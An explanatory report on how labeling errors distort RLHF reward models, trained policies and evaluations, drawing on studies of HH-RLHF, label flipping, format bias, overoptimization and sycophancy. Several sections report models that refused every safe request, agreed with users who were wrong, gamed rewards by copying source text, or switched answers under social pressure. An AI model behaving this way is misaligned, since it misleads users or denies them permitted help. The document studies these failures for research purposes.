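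Even this check can fail when everyone shares the misreading. In the voting example, suppose a developer fits a Dawid–Skene model to the labels. On the misread items, 80% of labelers give the wrong answer. The labels would look exactly the same if that answer were right and the labelers were 80% accurate on every item. The fitted model will match this second explanation. It will fit the data perfectly but estimate everyone's accuracy at 80%, when the true figure is 71%. More labelers, more items and better software won't help, because both explanations predict the same labels.

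To tell them apart, the developer needs information from outside the labels. Suppose it has reliable answers for 100 randomly chosen items, and nine people have voted on each. According to the fitted model, the vote should be wrong on about two items, but the vote would be wrong on about 16, far too many to explain by chance.

The people who supply the reliable answers must not have misread the guidelines in the same way as the labelers. An answer key made from items on which earlier labelers agreed unanimously, like the one for the tweets, could contain the same mistake. A developer without a better key could instead recruit three groups of labelers and train them separately. If it assumes that the groups misread the guidelines independently, it can treat each group's majority vote as one person's label and estimate the three error rates as before. But that assumption is hard to defend if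 all three groups learn the task from the same badly worded guidelines.

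## What do labeling errors do to a reward model?

Random errors mostly shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores. The model still ranks most pairs of answers correctly until roughly a third of the labels are wrong. Errors that consistently favor one kind of answer can do far more damage per label. In one experiment, about 100 biased labels among more than 70,000 gave a reward model a clear preference for lists.

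Most of the evidence comes from researchers who spoil labels on purpose, because nobody knows which labels in a real dataset are wrong.

### How many labels in HH-RLHF are wrong?

Researchers have often used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, to study label errors. Two published figures, 27% and 39%, are not reliable estimates of its error rate.

The lower figure comes from Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*. They asked GPT-4 four times which answer was better in each of 76,256 training pairs. In 20,938 pairs (27%), GPT-4 contradicted the original label at least three times, and the researchers adopted its choice. GPT-4's answers split two against two on another 2,368 pairs.

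GPT-4's instructions differed from the crowdworkers'. Its prompt told it to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas Anthropic had collected separate comparisons for each. The prompt also always listed the originally preferred answer first. If GPT-4 tended to favor the first or second answer, the count would be skewed, and asking four times would repeat the bias. GPT-4 also disagreed more where the choice was probably harder. It contradicted 42% of the labels in a test set of answers from models already trained with RLHF, compared with 23% in the basic helpfulness set.

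The 39% figure is the share of labels that Pan and colleagues flagged with Cleanlab, which compares each label with the prediction of a classifier trained on other parts of the data. Their classifier probably judged single answers, not pairs.

In their results for other datasets, Cleanlab flagged 48% of SHP, which also consists of comparisons, but only 1% to 6% of three datasets in which each answer has its own rating. The high figures are probably due more to the format of the data than to the labelers.

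A conflict between a label and a reward model's scores for the two answers can't prove the label wrong. Honest labelers sometimes choose the slightly worse of two close answers, and if the reward model has learned a bias from the labels, its scores will conflict with accurate labels.

Anthropic's researchers also disagreed with the crowdworkers who labeled HH-RLHF about 37% of the time. If every disagreement came from a mistake, and both groups made mistakes independently and equally often, each group would have been wrong about 24% of the time. Some of the disagreements must be differences of judgment over close pairs, so the true rate of mistakes could be well below 24%.

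### Reversing labels at random

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four preference datasets after reversing some of the labels at random. They started from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, all small and old by today's standards. They measured accuracy as how often the reward model scored the preferred answer higher. With 30% of labels reversed, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their original accuracy. They concluded that performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels were reversed.

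The percentage of accuracy a reward model keeps understates the damage, because random guessing is right half the time. If a model is normally right on 70% of pairs, guessing would still achieve 71% of its accuracy. The worst result was for Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF, which kept 78.9% of its accuracy. Starting from 70%, it would fall to 55% and lose about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. A model that kept 95% would fall to 66.5% and lose about a sixth of its advantage.

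Afsharrad and colleagues ran a more recent test with Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2, where labelers rate their preference from −3 to 3. The researchers replaced some labels with random points on that scale. They then tested the reward models on RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs for which the better answer is known. A random replacement favors the wrong answer three times in seven, which gives the middle column:

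| Labels replaced at random | Labels now favoring the wrong answer, if all were right before | Average RewardBench accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% |

The first drop may be partly chance, since scores in a second experiment moved by almost four points without any clear pattern.

In that second experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one step up or down the scale with equal probability. Even when they moved every label, accuracy was 84.6%, slightly above the result with the original labels. They call these changes systematic noise and conclude that their method absorbs systematic bias, but the upward and downward moves largely cancel out. A single step also never turns a preference for one answer into a preference for the other, because a label of 1 becomes either 0 or 2. The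 result shows that a reward model can cope with imprecise labels, but the experiment didn't test what happens when labelers all lean the same way.

### Would a labeler notice a wrong label?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether labelers notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. Ten of the comparisons were each followed by a new page that showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for reasons. On four of those pages, the answer shown was the one the person had rejected.

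The participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's link to the "morning star" through the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% is not an error rate for labels. People had already made their choice before the swap, and ordinary labeling doesn't include one. It also doesn't mean that 91% of the choices were arbitrary, as the written reasons show:

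| What the participant wrote after a swap | Share of swaps |
| --- | --- |
| An objection | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the substituted answer | 21.0% |
| Something too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Only the third row clearly shows people defending a choice they hadn't made. The people in the second row apparently remembered what they had liked and didn't look closely at the new page. Some people may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since nine who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterward.

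The experiment does suggest that labelers are unlikely to catch an error that software introduces after they click. Professional labelers might catch more of these errors than Wu's participants did, since their software often keeps both answers on the screen. Wu cites a real software error, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4. People found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

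Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. None of the fifteen is among the strongest today. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons, and Wu then thanked it for preferring the other answer. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

The models could reread their first reply, so they didn't have to rely on memory. When that reply contained the choice without reasons, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every error.

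Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another version, Wu described the model's choice correctly but added that the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider. Among the 13 models that received the right version of this test, the median model switched to the other answer 91.4% of the time. A developer can avoid this problem by not telling its AI judges which answer it favors.

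### Why accuracy can hold up while the margin collapses

Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF with 10% to 50% of the labels reversed at random, starting from two language models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). The main measure was the average margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in test pairs. Wu estimated that reversing 16% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and that it took 33% to do so for Gemma.

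The formula for random flips predicts something close to this. For pairs with small margins, a flip rate of ε multiplies the fitted margin by about 1 − 2ε, so reversing 25% of the labels should halve it. Halving every margin doesn't change which answer scores higher, and accuracy depends only on that. A prediction counts as correct whether the reward model gives the better answer a 51% or a 99% chance of winning. Shen and colleagues saw margins shrink in their models, whose predicted probabilities gathered around 50% as they reversed more labels.

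A smaller margin can still do harm. If the rewards shrink and the penalty for changing the policy stays the same, the policy will learn less from them.

Random errors also change some rankings, and accuracy hides many of these changes. Wu reports how often the DeBERTa models ranked a test pair differently from the model trained on the original labels, and how much their accuracy fell. From these two figures we can work out how many rankings changed in each direction, with "right" meaning that the ranking matches the test label:

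| Labels reversed | Pairs ranked differently | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Fall in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 11.3% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 0.9 points |
| 30% | 20.4% | 12.5% | 8.0% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 43.7% | 30.6% | 13.2% | 17.4 points |

With 10% of the labels reversed, the reward model's preference changed on about one pair in nine, but nearly half of the new preferences matched the test labels. Some changes would have occurred anyway, because two reward models trained on identical labels can differ on close pairs.

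Errors in the test labels also hide some of the damage. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, a real two-point drop in accuracy will look like a one-point drop.

As the labels became less informative, the reward models relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% reversed. With 50% reversed, the labels carried no information about quality, but longer answers still tended to get higher scores (rank correlation 0.39). Random labeling errors can therefore leave a reward model with a systematic bias.

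### Errors on close pairs and clear pairs

Labelers probably make more mistakes when two answers are close. Wu compared the effects of errors on close and clear pairs by reversing the labels on either the 30% of training pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while reversing the clear pairs left it largely intact. The DeBERTa model changed its ranking on 40% of test pairs when the close pairs were reversed and on 23% when the clear pairs were.

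This result is surprising because labelers are nearly as likely to choose one answer as the other when the two are almost equally good, so reversing those labels should remove little information. Reversing the labels on the clearest pairs should teach the model that plainly worse answers are better. Wu argues that close pairs contribute more to training because the model is still unsure about them. That is true of correct labels, but a reversed label on a clear pair causes an even larger update because it contradicts a confident prediction.

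The result held for both models, so it may be real. But Wu doesn't say which model's scores decided which pairs were close, and another model's scores could have grouped the pairs differently. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before developers decide where to look for errors.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Wu also tested whether the damaged reward models could still pick good answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers. Wu took the answer each reward model scored highest among the first one, two, four and so on up to all 64. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored these picks.

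When the original reward model chose the answers, the score rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as Wu reversed more labels and disappeared when half were reversed, at which point the reward model chose no better than chance. Because the original reward model also scored the answers, these results show how far the models trained on reversed labels departed from it, not how good the answers were for people.

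For every reward model, including the one trained on 50% reversed labels, the highest score rose as more answers were scored. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization. The rise is unavoidable, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A rising score is therefore not evidence that the answers are improving.

A developer can detect the damage by comparing the reward model with one trained on clean labels. Wu used a statistical test to compare single models trained with and without reversed labels, and found a difference in 64% of comparisons when 10% of labels were reversed and in all of them when 20% were. But a developer who had clean labels would not need the faulty ones.

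### A few hundred labels that lean the same way

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed that a small amount of biased data can change a reward model. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every pair in which an answer used the format they were testing, either bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in format, with the label favoring the formatted version.

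The effect was measured by giving the reward model 200 other pairs that differed only in format. An unbiased model should choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Biased pairs added | How often the model preferred bold text | How often the model preferred lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
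| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Reversing 0.7% of labels at random would have almost no measurable effect. The biased pairs have a large effect because only format can explain their labels, and all the labels favor the formatted answer. The researchers had also removed any examples that might have counteracted the bias. In an ordinary dataset, the formatted answer is sometimes worse, and pairs labeled that way would weaken the bias.

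### Which experiment looks most like real violations?

Random reversals are a good model of the errors made by labelers who click without reading. If these labelers produced 20% of the labels, about 10% of all labels would be wrong, and by Wu's figures accuracy would fall by about one point. Most developers could accept that loss if carelessness were the only problem.

A misread rule is more like the format experiment, because it produces the same mistake whenever the rule applies. The InstructGPT labelers who may have rewarded hedging and the HH-RLHF crowdworkers who preferred answers with broken links fit this pattern. A single labeler may be enough to cause a similar effect. About 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of HH-RLHF, or 4% each on average. If one of them had a habit that applied to most of the pairs they saw, it could affect several times as many labels as the 0.7% in the experiment.

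The format experiment probably overstates the damage that each biased label does in practice, because real labels rarely isolate a habit so clearly. A labeler who likes lists will compare answers that also differ in accuracy, length and tone, and colleagues without the habit will label similar pairs differently.

Labelers who secretly use a chatbot could also introduce systematic errors. Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature. It preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, with links 87.25% of the time and with emojis 86.75% of the time. If many labelers had asked GPT-4 Turbo which answer was better, their labels would have shared these biases. Newer chatbots may have different biases, but labelers who use the same chatbot will still tend to make the same mistakes.

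None of these experiments used real violations by labelers. For a more realistic test, researchers could give some labelers a misleading version of the guidelines and others the correct one, have both groups label the same pairs, and train a reward model on each group's labels. They could then vary how many labels came from the misled group.

### What cleaning the labels achieves

Liu and colleagues tested their cleaned version of HH-RLHF by training two language models on it with direct preference optimization. Both models scored higher than when trained on the original data. On the mixed test set, the average score rose from −10.1 to −9.4 for Pythia-2.8B and from −9.3 to −9.0 for LLaMA-7B.

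The scores came from Starling-34B, a reward model trained on AI feedback, so they may simply reflect GPT-4's preferences. The researchers had also removed toxic, empty and duplicate answers, so the improvement can't all be due to reversing labels.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used human labels to correct an AI's mistakes instead. Their method works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs.
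2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and sort the pairs by how strongly it agrees with each one.
3. They reverse the labels that it contradicts most strongly, and have people label some of the other doubtful pairs.
4. They train a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels that look most reliable, then repeat the process.

They used the final reward model to relabel the whole dataset and trained a language model on the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared that model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows how often it preferred the newly trained model, for HH-RLHF and for TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts:

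| Labels used in training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for 6–7% of pairs chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with human labels for 6–7% of pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF's lead over human labels is small. With 1,000 test prompts, a 2.4-point gap could easily be due to chance, although RLTHF led on both datasets. The gap between RLTHF and randomly chosen human labels on HH-RLHF is more convincing and suggests that choosing which pairs people check matters a great deal.

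The first and last rows also cast doubt on whether GPT-4 can identify the errors in HH-RLHF. If GPT-4 were usually right when it disagreed with the crowdworkers, training on GPT-4o's labels should have produced a better model than training on theirs, but it produced a worse one. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of GPT-4 and different judges.

Cleaning the labels did very little without new human input. When Xu and colleagues ran their method on HH-RLHF with no new human labels, the reward model's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.7% over five rounds. It reached 87.7% with new human labels. A reward model can help identify labels that don't fit what it has learned, but someone has to determine whether the label or the model is wrong.

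Researchers can more easily tell whether cleaning works when they introduce the errors themselves. Pan and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels in HelpSteer and trained a reward model to ignore labels that disagreed with those on similar answers. This increased the share of variation the model explained in the untouched test labels from 9% with ordinary training to 31%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the figure rose from 64% to 77%. However, the errors were random, unlike those made by labelers who misread their instructions in the same way.

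Removing a systematic bias can mean discarding a lot of good data. Without any correction, a reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Deleting every pair with either format brought both figures close to 50% but removed 57% of the data. Accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

They had more success with a reward model that gives two scores, one for quality and one for format. Training penalizes the quality score if it rises with the amount of bold text or the number of list items, and the developer then uses only the quality score. This model scored bold text higher 50.5% of the time and lists higher 53.0% of the time, and its accuracy on the harder questions was 72.8%. But the developer has to know which bias to look for and be able to count it, and a misread guideline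 may leave nothing in the text as visible as bold words.

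## What happens when a model is trained against a reward learned from faulty labels?

Training can turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong bias in the model. If labelers favor a forbidden feature in 55% of comparisons, training against the resulting reward can raise the share of the model's answers with that feature from 10% to 45%. Two OpenAI projects had problems of this kind, but both had gaps in their guidelines, so many of the labels that caused the problems may not have violated any rule.

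### How a small bias grows

The penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the formula for the policy with the highest reward after the penalty:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

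Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is the reward model's score, and ∝ means that the results need rescaling to add up to 1. The smaller β is, the more a difference in score matters.

Suppose the guidelines forbid opening with a compliment such as "Great question!", but when two answers are otherwise equal, labelers choose the one with the compliment 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the compliment adds ln(55/45), or about 0.2, to an answer's score. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a compliment by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If the starting model opened 10% of its answers with a compliment, the odds rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, and the trained model opens 45% of its answers with one.

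| β | Odds of a compliment multiplied by | Answers with a compliment after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.03 | about 800 | 99% |

With β = 1, training multiplies the odds by 55/45, the ratio by which labelers preferred the compliment. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by (55/45)^10, or about 7.4. Low values are realistic, since *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used 0.05 for its main models.

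The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the labelers' preference exactly, that answers with and without a compliment are otherwise equally good, and that training reaches the best possible policy. Real training often falls short of the best policy. When Ziegler and colleagues tested their method on a reward they knew exactly, the policy was still well below the optimum after 2 million training samples, the number they used in their main experiments. If compliments usually came with worse answers, the lower quality would also make the trained policy less likely to give compliments.

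Random errors have the opposite effect. They shrink the differences between scores, which acts like a larger β, so the policy picks up less of any bias in the labels.

The effect also depends on how often the starting model gives compliments. If it did so in only one answer in 10,000, the same bias would raise that to about seven in 10,000. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that wrong rewards have a negligible effect on training if they apply only to answers the starting model is very unlikely to give. A labeler's mistake is therefore most dangerous when it rewards something the model already does fairly often.

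### Summaries that copied the article

Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers from Scale AI read each text and chose the best of four summaries. The guidelines, which did not mention copying, were to prefer summaries that were useful, accurate and understandable on their own, and to penalize information that wasn't in the text.

The trained models turned out to be what the researchers call "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The researchers also counted how often a summary opened with the first three words of the source:

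| Summaries | Reddit posts | News articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 1.3% | 10.4% |
| After training on 60,000 labels | 28.3% | 77.6% |
| Written by people | 0.6% | 5.1% |

The odds of such an opening rose about 30-fold on both kinds of text. The labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human-written summary, by similar margins.

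Copying has an advantage, because a sentence lifted from an article is usually still true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries produced 8 accurate Reddit summaries and 19 accurate news summaries. A labeler who followed the guidelines carefully could well have preferred the copies.

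Ziegler and colleagues doubted that this explained why copies also beat summaries written by people. They suspected that some labelers mainly checked for copying, because it is quick to check, and so replaced the researchers' idea of quality with an easier test. But the researchers inferred this from the results and did not observe how the labelers worked.

Such habits were hard to catch in time because the project used labels for training almost as soon as they arrived. By the time Scale AI identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's work. The researchers often noticed drops in label quality only after a training run had finished.

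### What changed a year later

For their 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches and supervised labelers much more closely. New labelers went through paid training, where they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours or in video calls. The researchers also dismissed the weakest performers.

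Some of the changes discouraged shortcuts. The researchers paid labelers by the hour rather than by the comparison. Before seeing the original post, labelers had to write down what they understood from each summary, which is difficult to do without reading the summary. To detect gradual changes in labelers' standards, the researchers included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches and watched whether the preference between them shifted.

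Labelers agreed with the researchers much more often than in 2019. The raw percentages are misleading because the 2019 labelers chose among four summaries and the 2020 labelers between two, so the table adds kappa, which corrects for chance:

| Who agreed on Reddit summaries | 2019 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers with each other | 61% (kappa 0.48) | 73% (kappa 0.46) |
| Labelers with researchers | 38% (kappa 0.17) | 77% (kappa 0.54) |

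The main text of the 2019 paper gives 46% instead of 38%, which would make the kappa 0.28. The 77% comes from a subset of comparisons, and the estimate for all the 2020 training data is 73%, or a kappa of 0.46. The 2020 figures leave out comparisons in which someone had no preference, which raises agreement. Even so, the improvement is large, and the researchers agreed with each other about as often as before.

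Training on human feedback also no longer increased copying much. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of each summary's pairs of consecutive words that also appeared in the post. With training, this share rose from 49% to 53% for their smaller model and fell from 49% to 46% for their larger one. Labelers now gave poor ratings to Reddit summaries that only copied the opening sentences.

Better labeling may not be the main reason for the change in copying. The 2020 models were larger and had learned to imitate human-written summaries before reinforcement learning began. In 2019, under the old guidelines, Ziegler and colleagues had also tried starting from a model trained to imitate summaries. This cut the copying of whole sentences from 71% to 6% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 30% on news articles, which fits the formula, in which a habit that is rare at the start is harder to amplify.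 The rise in agreement is better evidence that the labelers' new training and supervision worked.

Some of the labels that looked wrong in 2019 may also have been right. The better-trained labelers of 2020 still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, giving the sentences an average score of 6.23 out of 7 and the summary 5.54. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which the difference was at least three points. In 13 of them, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. They concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably.

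### Hotline numbers and needless refusals

In another OpenAI experiment, some labelers ranking answers to requests about self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, use this as an example of labelers having to rely on their own assumptions when instructions are not specific enough.

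Another gap in the instructions led a trained model to refuse every safe request in its evaluation. Labelers collected four answers to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The researchers asked for varied answers but didn't say how often the answers to a safe prompt should include a refusal, which would be rated as a bad answer. Only a third of the safe prompts had one, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data. Every individual rating could have been correct, because the problem was which answers labelers had collected. The researchers then added bad refusals by hand and trained a second model, which no longer refused everything.

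Their alternative, called rule-based rewards, puts the safety rules directly into the reward:

1. Researchers break the safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer criticizes the user".
2. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a given answer.
3. The researchers fit a weight for each statement so that the total score ranks a set of AI-generated example answers in the order the policy requires.
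4. During reinforcement learning, they add this score to that of a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

The total reward is r(helpfulness) + Σ wᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is the estimated probability of statement i, or of a group of statements, and wᵢ is its weight. The method still needs some human labels, since the researchers labeled 518 answers themselves to refine the instructions for the language model in step 2.

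They compared three models by how often they avoided unsafe content and how often they answered safe requests. The F1 score combines the two rates, a and b, as 2ab/(a + b):

| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Answered safe requests | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness labels and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

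The model trained on human safety labels was the safest of the three. But it refused so many harmless requests that it had the lowest F1 score, below even the model without safety training. A developer that considers an unsafe answer worse than a needless refusal might still choose this model.

It is unclear how much of the difference between 97.1 and 91.7 came from labelers breaking their instructions, because Mu and colleagues changed several things at once. They replaced labelers' ratings with explicit rules, skipped the step in which a reward model learns the rules from examples, and adjusted the system by hand against their own labels. They did not collect a second set of human labels under better instructions, which would have shown how much the gaps in the first set contributed. The labelers also had several months' experience with similar prompts and instructions, and nobody reports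 how often they departed from their instructions.

The F1 score wouldn't have detected the hotline problem either, because an answer with a useless phone number contains no unsafe content and is not a needless refusal. With the default settings, rule-based rewards did poorly on the style of answers to people in distress. The researchers improved the style by including more prompts from people in distress in the training.

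### Agreeing with users who are wrong

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. Their result applies to any behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't. In the notation used here:

change in how often the behavior occurs = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

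The starting model shows the behavior with probability p. The average of exp(r/β) is m₁ for answers that show it, m₀ for answers that don't, and Z for all answers. In the compliment example, the change is 0.1 × 0.9 × (7.4 − 1) / 1.64, or 0.35, so the rate again rises from 10% to 45%. This version does not assume that the two kinds of answer are otherwise equally good.

The term p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never shows the behavior. Training will therefore hardly change a model that corrects the user about a fact nearly every time. Because of the exponential, a few answers with very high scores can dominate the average, so when β is small, training can increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers score lower on average than corrections.

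When β is large, the direction depends on the average scores. Shapira and colleagues relate these scores to the labelers' choices through a measure of bias, the average log-odds that labelers prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can point the opposite way from the preference in most pairs. Suppose labelers favor agreement 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, and favor correction 95 to 5 in the tenth. The average is (9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10, or about −0.11, so the reward favors correction because the one strong preference outweighs the nine slight ones.

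To see how often public reward models favor agreement, the researchers took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, then scored the answers with the reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and fell on the others.

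The experiment begins with finished reward models, so it can't show that labelers caused the bias. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Labelers might prefer these answers because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If they share it, the problem should be worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, as HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did. The researchers call this prediction a conjecture, and the paper doesn't appear to report any test of it.

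They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract β × ln(m₁/m₀) from the score of every agreeing answer. For the compliment, the correction is 0.2, the same amount that the labelers' bias added. To apply it, the developer needs a reliable way to detect the unwanted behavior, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Too much training, even on accurate labels

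A model can get worse during training even if every label is correct. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing labelers with a large reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The large model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers and always chose the one it scored higher, so every label was correct. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and then optimized policies against them.

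As training continued, the true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the researchers found that these formulas fit the true score:

- choosing the best of n answers: d(a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at d = a/b. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern with human labels. People at first preferred the more heavily optimized summaries, but eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

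A decline late in training is therefore not evidence of bad labels. Gao and colleagues also consider a reward model whose score is the true score plus independent random noise. If the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any apparent improvement is real, but the true score never falls. The decline they observed must have had another cause, such as errors that depend on the answer or have a different distribution.

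In Gao and colleagues' experiments, strengthening the penalty by raising β had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. A higher β would limit how much the policy learns from a labeler's bias, but also how much it learns from good labels. Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, can also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the true score.

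More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The limit depends on the smaller of log M and K. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M but raises the limit by only about 41%, and only if the developer also allows the policy to move further. The researchers tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of labelers, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

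Aouad and colleagues prove that the same law holds when labels contain independent random errors. Their proof does not cover a bias that labelers share, such as the one toward compliments.

### Labelers, users or guidelines?

Labelers are only one possible cause when a released model behaves badly. Developers can also train on feedback from users, who are not given labeling guidelines. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributes a deterioration in behavior to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. Developers choose those weights, so labelers would not be at fault under this explanation. The guidelines can also be at fault, as OpenAI's researchers suspected when InstructGPT hedged on easy questions.

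A software error can make a model learn the wrong behavior even when the labels are accurate. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the reward in a project meant to produce cheerful text. Labelers had followed their instructions and given very low ratings to sexually explicit passages. The model, now rewarded for low ratings, learned to write only such passages. Training continued while the researchers slept, and they later suggested that any labeler should be able to stop a training run that was going wrong.

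To show that labelers caused a behavior, a developer would have to compare their labels with the guidelines in force at the time, correct or remove any labels that broke a rule, and retrain the model with everything else unchanged. An outsider usually has only the finished model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking public models for the intense emotional reassurance that strained labelers might reward, but they do not infer how any particular model was trained. Such reassurance could also come from users who liked it or from a guideline that asked for warmth.

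## How do labeling errors distort evaluations?

Random errors by human labelers usually make good models look worse than they are and make differences between models harder to detect. When labelers make the same mistake as the model they are evaluating, a faulty model can look better than a correct one.

Human error enters evaluations through the votes that rank models, the grades on open-ended answers, and the answer keys of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

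### Votes that rank models

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a single score for each model, then ranks the models by score. The voters are unpaid and choose by their own standards, so a careless vote may not break any rule. It still affects the ranking just as a careless label would.

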